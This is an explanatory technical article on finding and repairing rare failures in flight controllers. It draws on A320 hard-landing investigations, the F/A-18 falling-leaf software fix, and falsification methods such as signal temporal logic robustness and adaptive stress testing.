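# Finding and repairing rare failures in learned flight controllers

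## Control laws, learned policies and rare states

A flight controller is the software on an aircraft that turns sensor readings and commands into movements of the control surfaces or changes in motor speed. Traditionally, engineers write it as a control law, which is a set of equations with rules for switching between them. A learned policy does the same job with a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters are set by training. Either kind of controller can fly well for thousands of hours and still fail in a state that almost never occurs, such as the second after a bounced landing or the recovery from a spin. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reach such a state. An engineer who finds a failure there still has to show that it is real and then remove it without causing another.

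### A landing as a closed loop

A flight controller and its aircraft form a closed loop. The controller moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft responds, and the controller uses the new sensor readings to choose its next command. A command that does little immediate harm can still lead to a bad state a few steps later.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, set out a vocabulary that fits any such loop. The state s describes the aircraft and its surroundings at one moment. The action is what the controller commands, and the disturbance x is whatever the outside world adds. A requirement (they call it a specification) separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. Once the engineers have fixed the controller, its actions follow from what it observes, so a simulator needs only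 the current state and the disturbance to produce the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

For an Airbus A320 about to land, the state includes height, airspeed, descent rate, pitch, the position of the thrust levers and whether the landing-gear struts are under load. The actions are elevator, thrust and ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift). A sudden tailwind is a disturbance. A bulletin from Britain's accident investigators on a hard landing at Luton (AAIB, 2013) gives limits that can serve as the requirement. The A319, a shorter A320, generates a load report if vertical acceleration exceeds 2.6 g at touchdown or in a bounce, or if the aircraft touches down at a descent rate above 9 feet per second. Exceeding either limit triggers an inspection. A failure state is a state that violates a written requirement, so under this one a touchdown at 2.7 g is a failure even if it doesn't damage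 the aircraft.

A SATA A320 arriving at Ponta Delgada in the Azores went well past that limit. According to FlightGlobal's report on the Portuguese investigation, the aircraft first touched down at 2.13 g, with its thrust levers still in the climb position, and bounced to 12 feet. During the bounce the levers came back to idle and the ground spoilers began to deploy. The aircraft then hit the runway at 4.86 g, but nobody was hurt.

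According to a landing procedure in a bulletin from the European regulator, EASA (2008), the spoilers stay retracted at touchdown if either thrust lever is above idle. The wing therefore kept producing lift after the first touchdown, and moving the lever to idle while the aircraft was in the air allowed the spoilers to extend. Airbus' *A Focus on the Landing Flare* describes another A320 in which the same lever movement, combined with full forward stick, drove the nose gear into the runway.

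According to the FAA's *Faulty Approaches and Landings*, when the main wheels hit hard, inertia keeps the tail moving down, which abruptly raises the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift rises sharply as a result and the aircraft bounces. The springiness of the tyres plays only a small part.

In both landings a pilot held the stick and the levers, with the control law between the pilot and the control surfaces. The landings are good evidence of how an aircraft and its mode logic behave in a bounce, but not of how a neural network would have handled the same few seconds.

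### What an engineer can read off each kind

A simplified pitch law (a textbook form, not Airbus's own equation) looks like this:

elevator command = K₁ × (commanded load factor − measured load factor) − K₂ × pitch rate

Load factor is lift divided by weight. K₁ and K₂ are feedback gains: the K₁ term pushes the aircraft toward what the pilot asked for, and the K₂ term damps the motion. The force from a given elevator deflection grows with the square of airspeed, so a gain that suits the approach would be far too strong in cruise. Engineers therefore keep the gains in tables indexed by speed and angle of attack, and the computer looks them up during flight.

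Control laws have mode switches as well as equations. According to a report on an accident at Tallinn by ESIB, Estonia's safety investigators, the A320's normal law has a flight mode, a flare mode and a ground mode. The sidestick commands load factor in flight mode, while in ground mode its deflection directly sets elevator deflection. The change to ground mode begins 5 seconds after both main gear legs compress, provided that pitch is below 2.5°, and takes another 5 seconds. The signal that starts the first 5-second delay is called "weight on wheels".

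An engineer can tell from such a design's gains how strongly the elevator will respond to a given error at a given speed. The switching conditions are explicit rules with numbers in them, so someone who knows the spoiler rule can work out the danger at Ponta Delgada by hand.

For a learned policy, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, give a compact example from a four-rotor drone. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Its inputs are the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the trajectory that it should be following, and its own recent actions. It outputs four numbers, a total thrust and a rotation rate about each of three axes, and a conventional low-level controller carries those out. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise a sum of rewards over a stretch of simulated flight:

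J = Σ γᵏ r(state, action, reference trajectory at step k)

Here r is the score for one moment of flight, and γ, which is at most 1, sets the weight given to later moments. Ren and colleagues note that the usual practice is to train a policy in simulation with randomised physics and freeze it before it flies, but their own drone keeps learning in the air.

The engineer can read the inputs, the outputs and their limits, the reward, and the range of conditions in the simulator. But there are 65,536 weights between the two hidden layers alone, and none of them corresponds to a rule like the one about spoilers and thrust levers. Running the network gives its answer for only one state at a time. Formal methods can prove properties of small networks, as Corso and colleagues point out, but they generally can't handle networks with millions of parameters. For those, the engineer has to search for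 failures in simulation.

### Where learned controllers fly today

Learned controllers have their clearest record on small drones. Ren and colleagues cite racing drones whose learned controllers have beaten expert human pilots, and their own quadrotor increased its peak speed from a cautious 2.0 metres per second to 7.3 after about 100 seconds of flight. They also warn that policies trained on randomised simulations can degrade badly when real conditions fall outside the simulated range.

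Aircraft that carry people are at an earlier stage. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a flight in which a system from the start-up Merlin Labs flew a Cessna Caravan to touchdown in a slight crosswind, with a test pilot in the left seat. Merlin has made hundreds of test flights and is still working toward FAA certification. It also holds a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo planes. The system uses a language model to follow air traffic control. CNN does not make clear whether a learned policy or an ordinary control law moves the controls, so the flight is weak evidence that learned policies are landing crewed aircraft.

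### Why transitions are risky

A transition state is a short-lived state between flight regimes, such as the passage from flare to ground roll, a bounce, a go-around, or a recovery from a spin. Hand-designed control laws have had trouble in these states, including the F/A-18 fighter's spin-like departures. One reason is that the mode logic switches during transitions.

A landing-gear rebound of around a second triggered the failure at Tallinn. An A320 was practising touch-and-go landings, and faults in its two main pitch computers had left the backup computers controlling the elevators. Each backup has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which get their gear data from separate units with unsynchronised clocks. By design, a channel that registers a main gear leg as extended for more than 1.02 seconds treats the aircraft as flying for the next 20 seconds. ESIB found in laboratory simulations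 that the timing difference can put one channel into flight law while the other stays in ground law. The two laws start with opposite elevator orders, and the mismatch trips a check meant for runaway actuators. The computer then releases the elevators, as both backups did at Tallinn.

According to FlightGlobal, the crew discovered the problem at about 130 knots, when the aircraft didn't respond to the stick. Its engines struck the runway before it climbed away, and the crew brought it back to land using trim as thrust failed. Each rule involved is easy to understand on its own, but the failure came from their timing. The recording isn't detailed enough to establish that timing, because the recorder sampled the gear once a second and the rebound could have lasted up to two seconds.

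Bounces produce milder versions of this. *A320, Copenhagen Denmark, 2022* describes a captain who pushed the thrust levers forward to go around just as the left gear's weight-on-wheels signal changed from ground back to air, and one thrust reverser stayed deployed. Airbus describes what appears to be the same event and attributes it to a short delay between the two engine computers in detecting whether the aircraft was on the ground.

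A learned policy has no mode switch unless its designers add one. It would probably still share the aircraft with spoilers and reversers that follow written rules, and the physics changes abruptly with or without a mode switch. Near the runway, ground effect makes the elevator less effective, according to the FAA. In a nose-high bounce, the speed can fall fast enough for the wing to stall before the next touchdown. Gain tables and training simulators both depend on a model of the aerodynamics, and a model fitted mostly to steady flight is least accurate in these conditions.

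The right response also changes abruptly with the height of the bounce. Flight Safety Foundation guidance is to hold the pitch and land after a bounce of less than about five feet, and to go around after a higher one. Pilots have little time to choose. *A306, Leipzig, Germany, 2024* describes a freighter that bounced four times, with the early touchdowns about three seconds apart. The spoilers added to a pitch-up that ended in a tail strike.

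A learned policy has the further problem that it seldom encounters rare states in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one simulated landing in 1,000 bounces, that the bounce lasts 3 seconds and that each run lasts two minutes. Bounces then make up one part in 40,000 of the training experience, and a policy that handles them terribly loses almost no average reward, unless the designers penalize crashes very heavily. Ren and colleagues mention that researchers who train through differentiable simulators (simulators that also supply gradients) sometimes end the run at the moment of contact, because contact makes the gradients unstable. A policy trained only that way would have no training data on what follows a touchdown.

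### The losing set

When a recorded flight ends in a hard landing, the command that caused it often came before the last one, though an engineer would naturally suspect the last one first.

At Luton the A319 was 32 feet up and 2.5 seconds from touchdown when the trainee captain began a series of nose-down inputs. The descent rate rose to just under 900 feet per minute. Both pilots then tried to go around, but the trainee pushed his stick forward while the commander pulled back. The aircraft adds the two signals, and the combined input was still nose-down. Both pilots then pulled their sticks fully back, and half a second later the aircraft hit the runway at 2.99 g and 12.5 feet per second.

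Full back stick was the right command, but it came too late. Just to remove the remaining 3.5 feet per second above the limit, the wing would have needed roughly 0.2 g of extra lift throughout that half second, and the aircraft first had to rotate to produce it. The aircraft was very probably already in the losing set. For a given wind, a state belongs to this set if every available sequence of actions starting there violates the requirement. The command responsible for the failure is the one that moved the aircraft into that set.

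The AAIB concluded that the landing might have been less severe if the commander had pressed the button that disables the other pilot's stick. This suggests the state was still recoverable when the two pilots' inputs began to conflict, although the AAIB didn't compute the boundary.

Blaming the first deviation can be just as wrong. Airbus describes a landing in which a nose-down input at 80 feet and a shift from headwind to tailwind came before a light bounce and a pitch angle of 12°. The Irish investigators, AAIU (2025), report a similar start to the landing of an A321neo, which bounced and then pitched up past its tailstrike limit after another pull on the stick. A crew at 80 feet can normally still go around, so the early push made the landing worse but did not make a bad outcome inevitable.

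At Ponta Delgada, the lever movement is the best candidate for the crossing. If the spoilers had removed all the lift at 12 feet, the aircraft would have fallen for about 0.9 seconds and hit at about 28 feet per second, three times the limit. Spoilers remove only part of the lift, so the real fall was gentler, but it left very little time to recover with the stick. A repair method that penalised only the final command before impact would, in the Luton case, make the policy less likely to pull up.

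### What the evidence has to settle

The existence of a failure is the easiest thing to establish, since one failing run is enough. Corso and colleagues use the term falsification for the search for a sequence of disturbances x whose run f(x) violates the requirement. For the bounce, x might be a gust history that ends in a second touchdown above 2.6 g. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence that none exists, because covering every possible disturbance can take a prohibitive number of runs.

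The failure probability is the chance that a disturbance drawn from p(x), a model of how often each disturbance occurs, leads to a violation. An engineer can also look for the single most likely failure, which helps in deciding what to repair first. A bounce that needs an implausible gust may not be worth much effort. Any error in p(x) affects both the failure probability and the choice of most likely failure.

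A failure in simulation may also be an artefact of the simulator. If the simulated struts are too springy, the search will find bounces that no real aircraft makes. Comparing the simulation with recorded flights or real hardware can expose this error, but running more simulations with the same struts won't.

Finding the cause takes a different kind of test, in which the investigator changes one thing and watches the result. ESIB simulated the backup computer's takeover at Tallinn once in flight law and once in ground law. The recorded elevator movement matched the flight-law run until the elevators centred, so the investigators concluded that flight law had been active.

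A repaired network must pass a rerun of the landing it failed, but passing is only weak evidence that the repair is sound, because changing the network's weights can alter its output in states far from the bounce. The effects of editing a written rule are more contained, but an edit can still have side effects. A rule that kept the spoilers retracted during every bounce would have prevented the deployment at Ponta Delgada, but it would also keep them retracted in small bounces, where, according to the Portuguese investigators, they can help to steady the aircraft.

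## Accidents and faults in hand-designed control laws

A long public record documents how a hand-designed control law in the US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet failed in a rare state and how a software edit repaired it. The Hornet, a twin-engined fighter that entered service in 1983, handled so well at low speed and high angle of attack that the Navy taught its pilots to fight in that range. In part of the range, however, the aircraft could enter a violent oscillation that pilots call the falling leaf. *F/A-18A-D Flight Control Computer OFP Versions 10.6.1 and 10.7* (Mitchell, 2004), a master's thesis by a Navy test pilot, reports that twenty Hornets had been lost to out-of-control flight, eighteen of them to the falling leaf, including eight since 1999.

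### The falling leaf

Pilots say an aircraft has departed when it stops responding to their commands. A departed Hornet may recover within seconds, or it may settle into a spin, which is rare in service, or a falling leaf. In a falling leaf, the aircraft rolls and yaws from side to side in step as it falls, with a period of 4 to 6 seconds and little or no damping. By Mitchell's figures, it can bank 100° either way while the angle of attack swings between about −10° and 70°. The sideways force in the cockpit reaches 1 to 1.5 g. A typical recovery takes 12,000 feet of altitude, and the worst have taken 24,000.

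Sideslip, the sideways angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going, drives the falling-leaf motion. *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas) explains that when both sideslip and angle of attack are large, the wings' tendency to roll in response to sideslip becomes extremely strong, and the aircraft loses its tendency to swing its nose back into the wind. The two effects have the same sign, so the roll rate and the yaw rate rise and fall together.

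That timing also holds the nose up. Most of a fighter's mass lies along its fuselage, and when the aircraft rolls and yaws at once, the nose and tail tend to swing outward from the axis of rotation. If p is the roll rate, r the yaw rate and I the moment of inertia about each axis, the effect on pitch is:

pitch acceleration = (I_yaw − I_roll) / I_pitch × p × r

With the Minnesota group's values for the Hornet, the fraction is 0.97. When the roll and yaw rates are at their typical peaks of 120° and 50° per second, this coupling alone would add about 100° per second of nose-up pitch rate every second. Since p and r change sign together, their product stays positive, and the coupling pushes the nose up during both halves of the oscillation. The stabilators (the all-moving horizontal tails) can't supply enough nose-down force to overcome it, so the pilot has to wait, with the "extraordinary patience"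 the flight manual recommends, for the oscillation to weaken.

Mitchell had his own departure in 1998, when he had fewer than 12 hours in the type. He was rolling out of a steep climb at 120 knots and 40° angle of attack when the aircraft stopped responding. He let go of the controls, as the procedure required, and lost about 14,000 feet before pulling out at 8,000. He wasn't sure that a steady falling leaf had set in, but he noticed the control stick moving sideways under the same force that was throwing him around the cockpit.

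### How validation missed it

Engineers usually start validating a control law at trim points, which are steady flight conditions such as a level turn at a fixed speed. Around each trim point, they replace the aircraft's equations with simpler linear ones and check that the closed loop is stable. They then use the full equations to run Monte Carlo simulations, which are large numbers of simulated flights with randomly drawn conditions. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the Hornet was validated extensively before it joined the fleet, but nobody detected the falling leaf.

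The linear checks could not have shown the falling leaf directly. A linear model that is stable at its trim point returns there after a disturbance of any size, whereas a real aircraft may recover from a small disturbance but not from a large one. The Minnesota group's full model goes into a falling leaf when it starts at 40° angle of attack and 20° of sideslip with the controls at zero, but its linear versions never do.

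A Monte Carlo simulation can in principle reach the falling leaf if its random draws include similar states. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) uses the Hornet losses as its example of nonlinear behaviour beyond the stall that such simulations can miss. Engineers often give a different explanation, that they could not model the aerodynamics accurately enough at these angles of attack. Both explanations may be true, but more runs would help only if the draws were too sparse.

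One warning had come during flight testing in November 1980, more than two years before the Hornet entered service. A development aircraft went out of control during dogfight trials from Patuxent River, the Navy's test base in Maryland, and crashed into the sea. Mitchell doesn't make clear whether the aircraft was in a falling leaf or a spin.

### Nineteen years to a repair

By 1984 the Navy knew the falling leaf well enough to change the Hornet's software because of it. The Hornet's cockpit displays show an arrow during a spin, and the pilot recovers by pushing the stick toward it. The falling leaf produced enough yaw to switch the arrows on, and they flipped from side to side as the aircraft swung. Version 10.1 of the flight control software made these false arrows less common but didn't eliminate them. Accident and hazard reports describe pilots who followed the arrows with the stick,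 which delayed or prevented recovery.

The official recovery procedure was also wrong for most of this time. For nearly twenty years it was full forward stick, based entirely on simulation. When the Navy finally tested it in a programme of five flights in 1999, forward stick made the departure worse. Releasing the controls worked. The final report called these recoveries "very dependable", and the Navy rewrote the manual to match. Seven more falling-leaf mishaps followed from 2000 on, and Mitchell concludes that the verdict was too optimistic, if not simply incorrect. Five flights were unlikely to be enough to establish how dependable a recovery from a rare motion is.

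A change to the control law itself had been available since 1990. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, had studied the two-seat Hornet at the Navy's request and recommended that the flight control computers respond to sideslip and to its rate of change. The Navy's engineers received the report well, but its pilots resisted because they expected the safer control law to make the aircraft less agile. In 1993 the Navy withheld its support as money moved to the Super Hornet, the Hornet's successor.

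According to *F/A-18A/B/C/D Flight Control Computer Software Upgrade* (Sohl, 2004), a briefing by the commander of the Navy's test pilot school, the design was developed in 1988–90, carried over to the new Super Hornet in 1993, and flight-tested on that aircraft in 1995–99. A proposal to bring it to the older Hornets followed in 2000, and the fleet received it as version 10.7 in June 2003.

The upgrade cost $15 million. The Navy had forecast that it would otherwise lose ten more Hornets, at $40 million each. At that price, the eight lost since 1999 were worth $320 million. That loss can't simply be attributed to shelving the 1990 proposal, because the Super Hornet's design ended up much more advanced than the proposal, according to Mitchell, and one essential part of the Hornet repair was new even compared with the Super Hornet. Still, for at least ten years the obstacles were money and the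 pilots' reluctance, not difficulty in finding the fault.

### What version 10.7 changed

Chakraborty and colleagues give a simplified version of both laws for flight at 350 feet per second. The ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, receive these feedback signals:

old law: 0.8 p

new law: 0.8 p + k₁ β + k₂ β̇

Here p is the roll rate, β is sideslip and β̇ is its rate of change. The β term acts like a spring that resists sideslip, and the β̇ term acts like a damper. The two new gains are 0.5 and 2, but their values are swapped between the paper's text and its appendix. The rudder and stabilator feedback is the same in both laws. The simplified version leaves out the differential stabilator, in which the two halves of the tail move in opposite directions. On the real aircraft, the new signals go there too.

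The reason for using the ailerons lies in how sideslip arises. In the aircraft's equations of motion, with α for angle of attack:

β̇ = p sin α − r cos α + terms for gravity, thrust and air forces

At an α of 5°, nearly all of the rotational part of the sideslip rate comes from yaw, so the rudder is the natural control. At 60°, a roll rate adds 0.87 of itself to the sideslip rate, while an equal yaw rate subtracts only 0.5 of itself. Sohl's briefing gives the practical rule that the rudder controls sideslip at low angles of attack and the rolling surfaces control it at high ones. The old law relied mainly on feedback to the rudder to limit sideslip.

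The Hornet has no sideslip sensor, and the upgrade could change only the flight control software, not the probes or the aircraft's other computers. The software therefore has to calculate β̇ from other measurements and integrate it to get β. That calculation needs α, but the Hornet's angle-of-attack probes are valid only up to 35°, and a falling leaf typically reaches 60° or 70°. At a true angle of 65°, with the roll and yaw rates at the peaks given earlier, the first two terms of the equation come to about 88° per second. With the probe's limit of 35° in place of the true angle, they come to 28° per second, so feedback based on the probe alone would have used about a third of the correct value.

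The engineers therefore wrote an estimator. It uses the position of the stabilators to look up how fast the angle of attack should be changing, then integrates that rate. The control law starts to blend in the estimate when the probe reads 31°, and by 33° it uses only the estimate for roll and yaw. Mitchell calls this the programme's highest technical risk, because the Super Hornet's developers had never had to build or test such an estimator.

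Another addition addressed the Hornet pilots' old objection that feedback suppressing all sideslip would make the pirouette impossible. This dogfight manoeuvre uses deliberate sideslip to swing the nose from high to low. In version 10.7, when the pilot pushes the stick and the rudder pedal hard in the same direction, the software adds a bias to the sideslip signal, so that the feedback drives sideslip toward a chosen value instead of zero. The upgrade as a whole made the aircraft more agile. At 40° angle of attack, the old Hornet could barely roll, but with version 10.7 it rolled predictably at 15° to 25° per second.

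A further change limits the roll rate when the pilot also demands a fast pitch-up. Under the old software, pulling the stick abruptly into a rear corner could cause a severe departure from controlled flight.

### Flight tests and a side effect

The Navy flew 68 test flights between May 2002 and April 2003 by Mitchell's count, and 70 by Sohl's. They included 48 spins and 63 tailslides, in which the pilot points the aircraft steeply upward until it stops and falls backward. The new software suppressed the falling leaf throughout the programme. In the recoveries from deliberate tailslides compared in Sohl's briefing, only the old control law left the aircraft in excessive uncontrolled motion.

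This is good evidence, because the crews were deliberately provoking the failure in the real aircraft, but it can't show how rare the failure has become. Even if each tailslide counted as an independent trial, 63 without a falling leaf would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 percent per tailslide. Mitchell, who flew the new software and admired it, wrote that only more time in the fleet could show how effective it was. He also warned that it doesn't prevent departures, and that a departure at low altitude would still destroy the aircraft.

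The first version to fly, 10.6.1, had a fault that partly undid the repair. The Hornet's automatic spin recovery mode switches on when an arrow is showing and the stick moves more than about 0.3 inches toward it. During violent motion in the two-seat test aircraft, the sideways force moved the stick by more than an inch with nobody holding it. The computer then switched to spin recovery mode, as though the pilot had followed the arrow. That mode drops all feedback, including the new sideslip terms, which the aircraft needs during such motion.

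Two-seat Hornets are more prone to this because their two linked sticks have more mass. When Mitchell pushed the stick 2 inches to one side on the ground and let go, it overshot the centre once in a single-seater and three times in a two-seater. He also reports that in the 2003 fiscal year two-seaters had 6.39 out-of-control events per 100,000 flight hours, against 3.63 for single-seaters, and were over three times as likely to crash. The stick measurements are better evidence than these comparisons. The out-of-control rates are based on four two-seater events and seven single-seater events, and the crash comparison is based on one crash of each type.

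The test team stopped flying for a week to study the data. In version 10.7 it raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.75 inches, so that only the strongest sideways forces can falsely engage the mode. The crews had already recorded movements of more than an inch, so the fault is rarer but still possible. A much higher threshold would presumably make it harder for a pilot in a real spin to switch the mode on.

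With version 10.6.1, the aircraft also sometimes departed again just after recovering from a spin, because spin recovery mode stayed armed too long. It could depart in a roll when the load under its wings was uneven, and its rudder pedals were too sensitive for aiming the gun. The team corrected these problems in version 10.7 and then flew spot checks across all the configurations and manoeuvres. The development flights had cost $2.8 million, and the spot checks added about $1.0 million, roughly a quarter of the flight-test total.

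### Telling the two laws apart on paper

Chakraborty and colleagues at Minnesota tested whether the standard linear analyses could have distinguished the old law from the new one. They compared the two laws at eight trim points, four in coordinated flight and four with 10° of sideslip, at bank angles from 0° to 35°.

They began with the margins that certification normally uses. The gain margin measures how far the strength of one feedback loop can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. The phase margin measures how much delay the loop can tolerate, in degrees of an oscillation. A typical requirement is at least 6 decibels (a factor of two) and 45°. At the trim point with the worst margins, both laws met this requirement easily, and their margins for the rudder and stabilators were almost identical. The old law even had a slightly larger gain margin for the ailerons, at 43.4 decibels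 against 38.3.

An earlier version of the study, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, shows that a small difference in these margins means little. It left out the lag of the hydraulic actuators and gave a stabilator phase margin of 90.4° for both control laws. Including the lag lowered the margin by almost 24°, to 66.8°, but it was still the same for both laws.

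These margins are measured one loop at a time. When the group let gain and phase vary in all the loops at once, the two control laws still had similar margins. In the turn with 10° of sideslip, both had a phase margin of about 40°, which is slightly too low.

Analysis with the structured singular value (μ) did show a difference between the two laws. The engineer specifies what kind of error the aircraft model may contain, then calculates the smallest error of that kind that would make the closed loop unstable. That error has size 1/μ, so a larger μ means a more fragile design. The two laws score about the same if the errors stay within each control channel, but the old law is clearly worse if an error can carry over from one channel to another, so that an aileron command also disturbs the rudder or the stabilators. In flight with sideslip, the old law tolerates an error of about 33 percent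 and the new law tolerates 49 percent. This makes physical sense because the falling leaf couples roll, yaw and pitch.

The group also assumed errors of up to 10 percent in the aerodynamic coefficients. The new law's stability margin was about 1.3 times the old one's. The two laws differed most in the worst-case sideslip that a disturbance in the aileron and rudder channels could produce.

| Analysis in flight with 10° of sideslip | Old law | New law |
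|---|---|---|
| Rudder gain margin | 20.8 dB | 20.5 dB |
| Rudder phase margin | 68.7° | 69.5° |
| Peak μ, errors within each channel | 1.894 | 1.816 |
| Peak μ, errors that cross channels | 3.075 | 2.032 |
| Peak μ, errors in aerodynamic coefficients | 0.275 | 0.202 |
| Worst-case gain from disturbance to sideslip, with errors in aerodynamic coefficients | 2.41 | 0.748 |

These numbers probably would not have alarmed an engineer in 1982. They compare two laws, and only one existed then. The group also reported that both laws looked very robust and that neither showed any susceptibility to departure. The trim points lie between 15° and 21° angle of attack, far below the angles of a developed falling leaf, and the group had no aerodynamic data for flight with sideslip, so it approximated those effects. The study makes a fair case for adding μ analysis to validation, particularly with errors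 that cross channels, but it does not show that the method would have caught the Hornet's fault.

A companion paper, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011), analyzes large disturbances by estimating each law's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its trim point. It computes upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of flight states, that fits inside this region. For the upper bound, the computer simulates flights from random points on the surface of a large ellipsoid, shrinking it by half a percent whenever a flight diverges, until a set number of runs produces no more failures. For the lower bound, it searches for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that provably decreases along every path inside the ellipsoid. The new law was significantly more robust. The proof applies to a polynomial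 approximation of the aircraft, so any error in that approximation carries over to the lower bound.

A region of attraction depends on the control law, but a state is in the losing set only if no commands the aircraft could carry out would lead to recovery. Better commands may therefore recover the aircraft from a state where the old law never does. Version 10.7 didn't change the control surfaces or their limits, so it couldn't shrink the losing set and could only achieve recoveries that were already physically possible. The Super Hornet's designers could change the hardware too, and they doubled the stabilators' nose-down travel from 10° to 20°.

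### Turbo trim

The Super Hornet inherited the sideslip feedback but also had a control-law fault of its own. FlightGlobal reports that Super Hornet pilots are known to have accidentally entered inverted spins after tailslides at least four times. The investigators traced the spins to a feature called turbo trim, which helped the aircraft return quickly to ordinary 1 g flight after hard manoeuvring. If the pilot had let go of the stick, turbo trim could pitch the aircraft into a spin. Letting go of the stick is the official response to a departure in the older Hornet, so if Super Hornet crews had the same habit, the feature would have been most dangerous just after they responded correctly.

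Version 34-1 of the software removed turbo trim. It also changed the spin recovery logic and several other things, so flight tests can't isolate the effect of removing turbo trim. The diagnosis is still easy to follow, because the feature had a known purpose and engineers could explain what it did with the stick free. Removing it made ordinary flight somewhat less convenient.

Editing the control law didn't work as well on another Super Hornet problem. In 1997 test pilots found that the aircraft sometimes banked without a command near the speed of sound. Adjusting the flight control system and the movement of the leading-edge flaps cured only about 80 percent of the problem. The cause was a step in the wing's thickness at the folding joint, which disrupted the airflow. A porous door over the joint fixed this, but it clogged with dirt and paint in service and made buffeting start earlier.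 Boeing and the Navy later sealed the door again and added a fence to the wing.

### Reading the law and running the loop

Because the Hornet's control law was written out, its engineers could name the missing signal, add it to the surfaces where it would help most, and check that the rest of the law had stayed the same. They also built alternative gains into version 10.6.1 so that the crew could try a different setting in flight without waiting for new software. Changing one number could partly fix the false spin recovery.

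Some of this would carry over to a learned policy. An engineer can read a network's list of inputs and notice that sideslip is missing. But adding it means retraining the network, which can also change its commands in ordinary flight.

The Hornet's short edit also affected more than the falling leaf. The new sideslip terms affect every manoeuvre at high angle of attack, so they threatened the pirouette. The engineers foresaw that problem but not the one with the stick, although both of the numbers behind it were on record before version 10.6.1 flew. The threshold of 0.3 inches was already in the old software, and in April 2000 flight tests of two-seat Hornets had recorded the free stick moving by up to 0.79 inches in a falling leaf. The movement still surprised the test team two years later, so it seems nobody had compared the two numbers.

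The A320 accident at Tallinn also came from an interaction between simple rules. In the Hornet, the interaction involved the stick, a piece of hardware that an engineer reading the control law would have had little reason to think about.

A simulation of the whole loop can expose an interaction like this only if it includes the effects that cause it. Mitchell describes many hours of rehearsal in a manned simulator and a separate desktop program that predicted the trajectory of every manoeuvre. Neither revealed the problem with the stick, probably because neither reproduced the sideways force's effect on it.

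## Simulation experiments that search for harmful disturbances

The Hornet's test team rehearsed its flights in a simulator, but a rehearsal covers only the situations someone has thought of. In falsification, a search algorithm chooses the situations. It runs the simulator repeatedly with different gusts, pilot inputs or sensor errors, and uses the result of each run to choose the next. Any run that violates the requirement is a counterexample.

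### Turning a requirement into a number

The engineer first writes the requirement as a formula. A common language for this is signal temporal logic, which, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain, joins simple comparisons with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, use it for a test in which an F-16 fighter has to avoid the ground:

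always, from 0 to 15 seconds: altitude > 0

The computer then gives each run a robustness value, ρ, which measures by how much the run satisfied the formula. When a condition must always hold, only the worst moment counts:

ρ = lowest altitude between 0 and 15 seconds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft dives, levels off at 310 feet and climbs away, so ρ is 310. In a second run it enters the dive slightly faster and levels off at 85 feet, so ρ is 85. A pass-or-fail check would give both runs the same result, but the drop in ρ indicates that extra speed brings the aircraft closer to a failure. The algorithm adds more speed, and in the third run the simulated altitude reaches −40 feet. A negative ρ means a violation, so the third run is a counterexample.

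In longer formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the highest value over time.

Mixing units can misdirect the search. The A319's load report has two limits at touchdown, 2.6 g and 9 feet per second. A touchdown at 2.0 g and 8.3 feet per second leaves margins of 0.6 and 0.7, so ρ is 0.6, the load factor's margin. But the descent rate is proportionally closer to its limit, at about 8 percent below it compared with 23 percent for the load factor. Dividing each margin by its limit solves the problem here. Corso and colleagues point out, however, that scaling generally requires knowing the range of each variable, which engineers may not know in advance. Another option is to compute a separate ρ for each variable and have the algorithm learn which one to lower.

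### Looking for the most likely failure

A search that only lowers ρ tends toward extreme disturbances, such as gusts violent enough to crash almost any aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, AST, that instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. AST needs a disturbance model p(x | s), which gives the probability density of a disturbance x when the simulator is in state s.

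AST treats the simulator, with the controller inside it, as a black box. At each step the search algorithm chooses a disturbance and the simulator moves forward by one step. The simulator then returns the density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and a miss distance d, which measures how close the run came to one. The algorithm is a reinforcement learner, like the ones that train flight policies, except that its actions are the disturbances. Its reward has three cases:

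- log p(x | s) for each step before the run ends
- a constant R, zero or greater, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure

The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the likelihood of a sequence of independent disturbances is a product:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + log p(x₃) = log [p(x₁) × p(x₂) × p(x₃)]

The logarithm is an increasing function, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is also the most likely.

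In a landing with three gusts, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the reward for a gust of x standard deviations is −0.92 − x²/2. Suppose that R is zero and that two sequences of gusts both end in failure. The first has three gusts of 2, for a total reward of 3 × (−0.92 − 2) = −8.76. The second has one gust of 3.5 and two of zero, for a total of −8.88. The difference before rounding is 0.125, and e^0.125 is about 1.13, so the three moderate gusts are about 1.13 times as likely as the single severe one with two of zero.

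The moderate gusts are more likely than the single gust of 3.5, even though they add up to 6. The likelihood falls with the square of each gust, so one severe gust lowers it more than several moderate ones with the same total. For example, three gusts of about 1.17, which also add up to 3.5, are 59 times as likely as a single gust of 3.5. If the aircraft responds to the accumulated push, AST will therefore tend to find a run of moderate gusts, which an engineer who tests one severe gust at a time would miss.

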